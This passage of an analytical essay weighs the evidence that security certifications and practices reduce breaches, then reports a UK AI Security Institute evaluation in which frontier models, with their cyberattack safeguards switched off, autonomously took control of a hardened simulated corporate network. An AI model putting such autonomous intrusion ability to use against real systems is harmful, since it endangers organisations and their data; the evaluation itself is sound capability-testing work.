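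However, even if every careful firm and no careless firm got certified, selection would produce a difference of only 67 percent in this example. For selection alone to produce a 92 percent difference, careless firms would need at least 12.5 times the risk of careful ones, with the two groups sorting themselves perfectly. That seems unlikely. If the 92 percent figure accurately compares claim rates, some of the difference probably reflects a real benefit of the controls, but the published information isn't enough to calculate how much.

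Organizations that choose Cyber Essentials certification could differ greatly from those that do not. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organizations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1 percent of those eligible. Such a small group is unlikely to be typical. In the evaluation, 72 percent of the organizations that had never been certified used no other security scheme or standard. They rated their concern about an attack at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for Cyber Essentials users.

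The mix of certificate holders can also change. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* found that certifiers issued fewer than 500 certificates in January 2017 and almost 3,500 in January 2023. The change from 80 to 92 percent fewer claims doesn't show that the certificate became more effective, because different organizations held it.

A government could avoid this problem by introducing a mandate gradually. Suppose an agency requires a certificate for contracts that start in January but waits a year before requiring it for similar contracts that start in July. The January suppliers did not choose to be early, so a later difference in breach rates between the two groups would be much better evidence of the certificate's effect than a comparison of volunteers with everyone else. The agency would have to record breaches in both groups from the beginning.

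### Payment cards and ISO 27001

Companies that handle payment cards must follow the PCI Data Security Standard, which the card networks enforce through contracts. Verizon both assesses compliance with the standard and investigates breaches. Its *2015 PCI Compliance Report* states that none of the breached companies its forensic team had investigated over ten years was fully compliant at the time of the breach.

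This finding is weak evidence for the standard because it is nearly circular. An investigator who knows that thieves stole card numbers will look for the control that failed and usually find one. Nobody examines companies that escaped a breach as closely. Many of them were probably not compliant either, since Verizon also found that only 28.6 percent of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment. Verizon sells such assessments, so it also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

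The chief executive of the American retailer Target said that an assessor certified the company as compliant in September 2013. Two months later, attackers began stealing data from about 40 million cards. A critic can say that a certified company suffered one of the largest card thefts of its time, but a defender can reply that the breach proves Target was not really compliant. If every breach disproves compliance, no breach can count as evidence against the standard. A fair test has to use the company's status before anyone knew about the attack.

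Research on ISO 27001 has often looked at share prices instead of breaches. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) tests whether investors react when a company obtains ISO 27001 or Cyber Essentials certification. Researchers can easily observe share prices, but these don't measure whether certification reduces breaches. Investors might welcome a certificate because it will help the company win contracts, even if they expect it to have no effect on breaches.

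### Hospitals under security rules

American hospitals provide some of the best evidence on attestation because they have to disclose many breaches of patient data. From 2011 the federal government paid hospitals that attested to "meaningful use" of electronic records, which required them to analyze their security risks. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that attested with similar ones that did not, and compared how breaches changed in each group. This method handles selection better than a simple comparison because it removes fixed differences between the groups, but it can't rule out that the attesting hospitals were already improving for other reasons.

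The results depended on the kind of breach:

| Kind of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks by outsiders** | Fewer | No further improvement |
| **Accidents by staff** | More | Fewer |
| **Deliberate misuse by staff** | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The early rise in accidents may reflect staff learning a new records system, or hospitals noticing mistakes they had missed before. A study that stopped after the first year would have missed the later fall in accidents, and one that combined all breaches might have found no effect. The payments rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic records as well as for security, so the study can't isolate the effect of the risk analysis.

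*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014), an earlier study by Kwon and Johnson, is less encouraging for mandates. It found that healthcare organizations that invested in security before a failure had fewer failures afterward, but the benefit was smaller when outside pressure, such as regulation, prompted the investment.

One explanation is that organizations buy what they need when they invest voluntarily, but a rule shifts their spending to what the inspector will check. Another is, again, selection, since organizations that invest without being told to are probably more careful in other ways. Either way, a government should not expect a compulsory certificate to work as well as it did for volunteers, which is another reason not to apply the 92 percent figure to a mandate.

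### Scorecard results and reported vulnerabilities

If engineering practices work, software that follows them should contain fewer vulnerabilities. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with OpenSSF Scorecard, a tool that checks a public code repository, scores it from 0 to 10 on practices such as code review, and combines the scores into a weighted average. The practices are relevant to AI guidance because 13 of Scorecard's checks correspond to practices in NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which is the basis of NIST's profile for AI developers.

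The researchers had scores for almost 960,000 packages in the npm and PyPI software libraries and analyzed the 2,422 that had at least one publicly reported vulnerability. Packages with higher scores tended to have more vulnerabilities, although the researchers had expected them to have fewer. Each additional point on the overall score was associated with about half a vulnerability more. The relationship was weak, since the score explained only 4 percent of the variation between packages.

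The individual practices did not predict vulnerabilities well either. The best of four statistical models explained 12 percent of the variation, and one did slightly worse than guessing the average for every package.

The association between higher practice scores and more vulnerabilities does not show that good practices make software less secure. Popular packages tend to have more developers and better practices, but they also attract more people looking for flaws. Zahan and colleagues could not control for popularity, and the packages in their sample averaged 72 million downloads over a year. Some projects may also have adopted better practices after vulnerabilities were found. For example, a project that had ten vulnerabilities in 2019 might have introduced code review in 2020, which would give it both a high score and a high vulnerability count in the study.

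The choice of sample may also have hidden a benefit of code review. The study left out more than 99 percent of the packages with scores because they had no reported vulnerability that the researchers could use. If code review often prevents a package's first vulnerability, the packages it protected were among those left out. The study also provides no evidence on signed releases, because it dropped that check when the tool could not score it for 91 percent of the packages.

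Zahan and colleagues still recommend four practices as the most important for reducing vulnerabilities: active maintenance, code review, protection of the main code branch and a published security policy. Their data do not support this, because a practice can help predict the number of vulnerabilities without reducing it. For example, a security policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw, so it could easily increase the number of reports. Zahan and colleagues also cite a separate analysis of 12,786 Java projects by the software company Sonatype, in which code review and branch protection again helped to identify projects with known vulnerabilities. That makes the association more credible but doesn't establish what causes it.

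### What code scanners miss

Studies of code scanning usually measure how many flaws a scanner finds, not whether companies that use one suffer fewer breaches. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six scanners on 27 real projects with 192 known vulnerabilities. The scanners missed between 47 and 80 percent of them. Combining scanners reduced this to between 30 and 69 percent, depending on how strictly a detection was defined, but flagged many more functions to check.

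These rates may be too pessimistic, because the test included only vulnerabilities that had survived until someone reported them publicly, not any that the projects' own tools had caught earlier. The study is still a good reason not to treat a clean scan as proof of secure code. The experiments on AI-written code, in which scanner alerts fell much more than confirmed flaws did, support the same conclusion.

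A scanner's detection rate doesn't show how much harm it prevents, because that also depends on whether developers fix the flaws it finds and whether attackers would have exploited them. Suppose a scanner finds 50 of a product's 100 flaws, the team fixes 40 of those, and attackers would have exploited only two of the 100. The scanner would prevent 0.8 exploited flaws on average if those two were as likely as any others to be found and fixed, but none if both were of a kind that scanners can't detect. A study of detection rates would report 50% in either case.

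### Three problems with counting incidents

All of this research depends on records of breaches or vulnerabilities, and the records have serious faults.

**Unreported incidents.** Companies keep many incidents private, and a new security requirement often includes a duty to report them. Suppose suppliers have 50 incidents a year and report 10. If a new rule reduces the number of incidents to 40 but makes suppliers report 36 of them, the official count more than triples even though there are 20 percent fewer incidents.

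The records for AI are especially incomplete. According to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025), the AI Incident Database relies on people entering cases from media reports, and there is no standard method for judging an incident's severity or cause. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from that database, attributing 61 percent to misuse of AI and only 5 percent to supply chain problems. These percentages are a poor guide to which threats are most common, because a journalist can easily discover a fake video of a politician but will rarely hear that a company found a tampered model on its own server. The paper suggests that failures inside companies may be missing from the database for this reason.

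European reporting rules should eventually provide more evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that providers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents, although the EU has postponed most of their other obligations. The reports will go to the AI Office or national authorities, so researchers can use them only if those bodies share the data.

**More searching uncovers more flaws.** A vulnerability count depends on both the number of flaws and how hard people search for them. If developers find 15 of the 20 flaws in one program and five of the 50 in another, the first program has three times as many recorded flaws even though it is safer.

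AI has made it much harder to judge a security standard by the number of vulnerabilities that companies report. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project patched more than 1,000 in a month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. A company that adopted a new standard in 2026 and also began searching its code with AI would probably report far more vulnerabilities than in 2025, whether or not the standard worked. Counting only the flaws that attackers exploited, or measuring how long a company takes to fix each flaw, would be more informative.

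A study may count a company as certified even if its certificate covers only one office. Suppose that office has 10 percent of the company's computers and the certificate halves the risk there. If breaches are spread evenly across the computers, the whole company's risk falls by only 5 percent, which would be hard to detect. This problem largely doesn't affect the British insurance data, because the free policy is only for organizations whose certificate covers the whole organization.

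Even a certificate for the whole company does not cover its suppliers. *Governing at Machine Speed* describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, an open-source AI tool present in about 36 percent of cloud environments. Attackers put malicious code into two versions and stole passwords and keys from thousands of organizations. A certified company that installed one of those versions would count as a certified company that was breached, even if it had followed every rule in its certificate.

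### Whether older results hold against AI attackers

Nearly all of this evidence dates from when people carried out attacks. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had taken control of its hardest simulated company network without human help.

The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. It follows many recommended practices, such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and a separate workstation for administrators. AISI did not plant a weakness for the models to find. Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no password for the company's systems, and had to recover data that would give it administrative control of the research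 systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. As well as trying known tricks, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

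AISI's test conditions favored the models in several ways:

- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with cyberattacks.
- Automated software protected the computers, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an attack.
- AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
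- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the computers meant to stand in the way.

The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks. It is unclear whether the models would do better or worse in a real company, which has more monitoring tools but also forgotten accounts and employees who click on malicious links. Zorz reports that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' performance.

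GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, which is good evidence that it can do so reliably under these conditions. The 95 percent lower bound on its success rate is about 78 percent. But every run attacked the same network, and the router mistake was available each time. The result therefore shows that an AI attacker can compromise a network that follows much of the standard advice when nobody is monitoring it, but not how often this would happen to companies that follow the advice.

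Real attackers seem to be using AI in less sophisticated ways so far. A week before AISI's report, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access, and exploited no new weaknesses. According to the NCSC, best practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. This supports the older evidence for basic controls, though the NCSC can only describe attacks that somebody detected.

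The NCSC also warned that AI leaves less room for error, because an attacker's software can search everything continuously. A forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. This matters for certificates because they usually mean that a company had most of its controls in place on the day of the assessment. Cyber Essentials was designed to stop common attacks made with readily available tools, and those tools have improved greatly since the insurer collected its data.

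Suppose that certified firms used to have a 1 percent yearly risk of a breach and other firms had a 5 percent risk, so certification prevented 80 percent of breaches, or four a year per 100 firms. If AI triples both risks, to 3 and 15 percent, certification still prevents 80 percent of breaches, which is now 12 a year per 100 firms. But AI may be especially good at finding the few weaknesses that certified firms have left. If it raises their risk to 9 percent and other firms' risk to 15 percent, certification prevents only 40 percent of breaches, or six a year per 100 firms. Basic controls would be more valuable than before in both cases, but in the second, an insurer or buyer who still assumed an 80 percent reduction would estimate a certified firm's risk at 3 percent instead of 9.

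Monitoring may now deserve more weight than the older studies gave it. The NCSC says that current AI attack tools are "noisy" and easy to detect, although future ones may not be. A typical successful run against Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team time to disconnect the attacker. AISI did not test this, because its network had no security team.

AI attackers also allow experiments that were previously too expensive. Researchers could build several versions of the same network, each missing one control, and have the same model attack every version. Twenty runs on each of eight versions would cost about $27,000 in model usage at the median price. The researchers would choose which networks got which controls, so selection could not distort the comparison, and they would observe every breach. They could test AI security guidance in the same way. For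 example, they could store a dummy file of model weights on the network and measure how much longer the attacker takes to steal it when two people have to approve every export.
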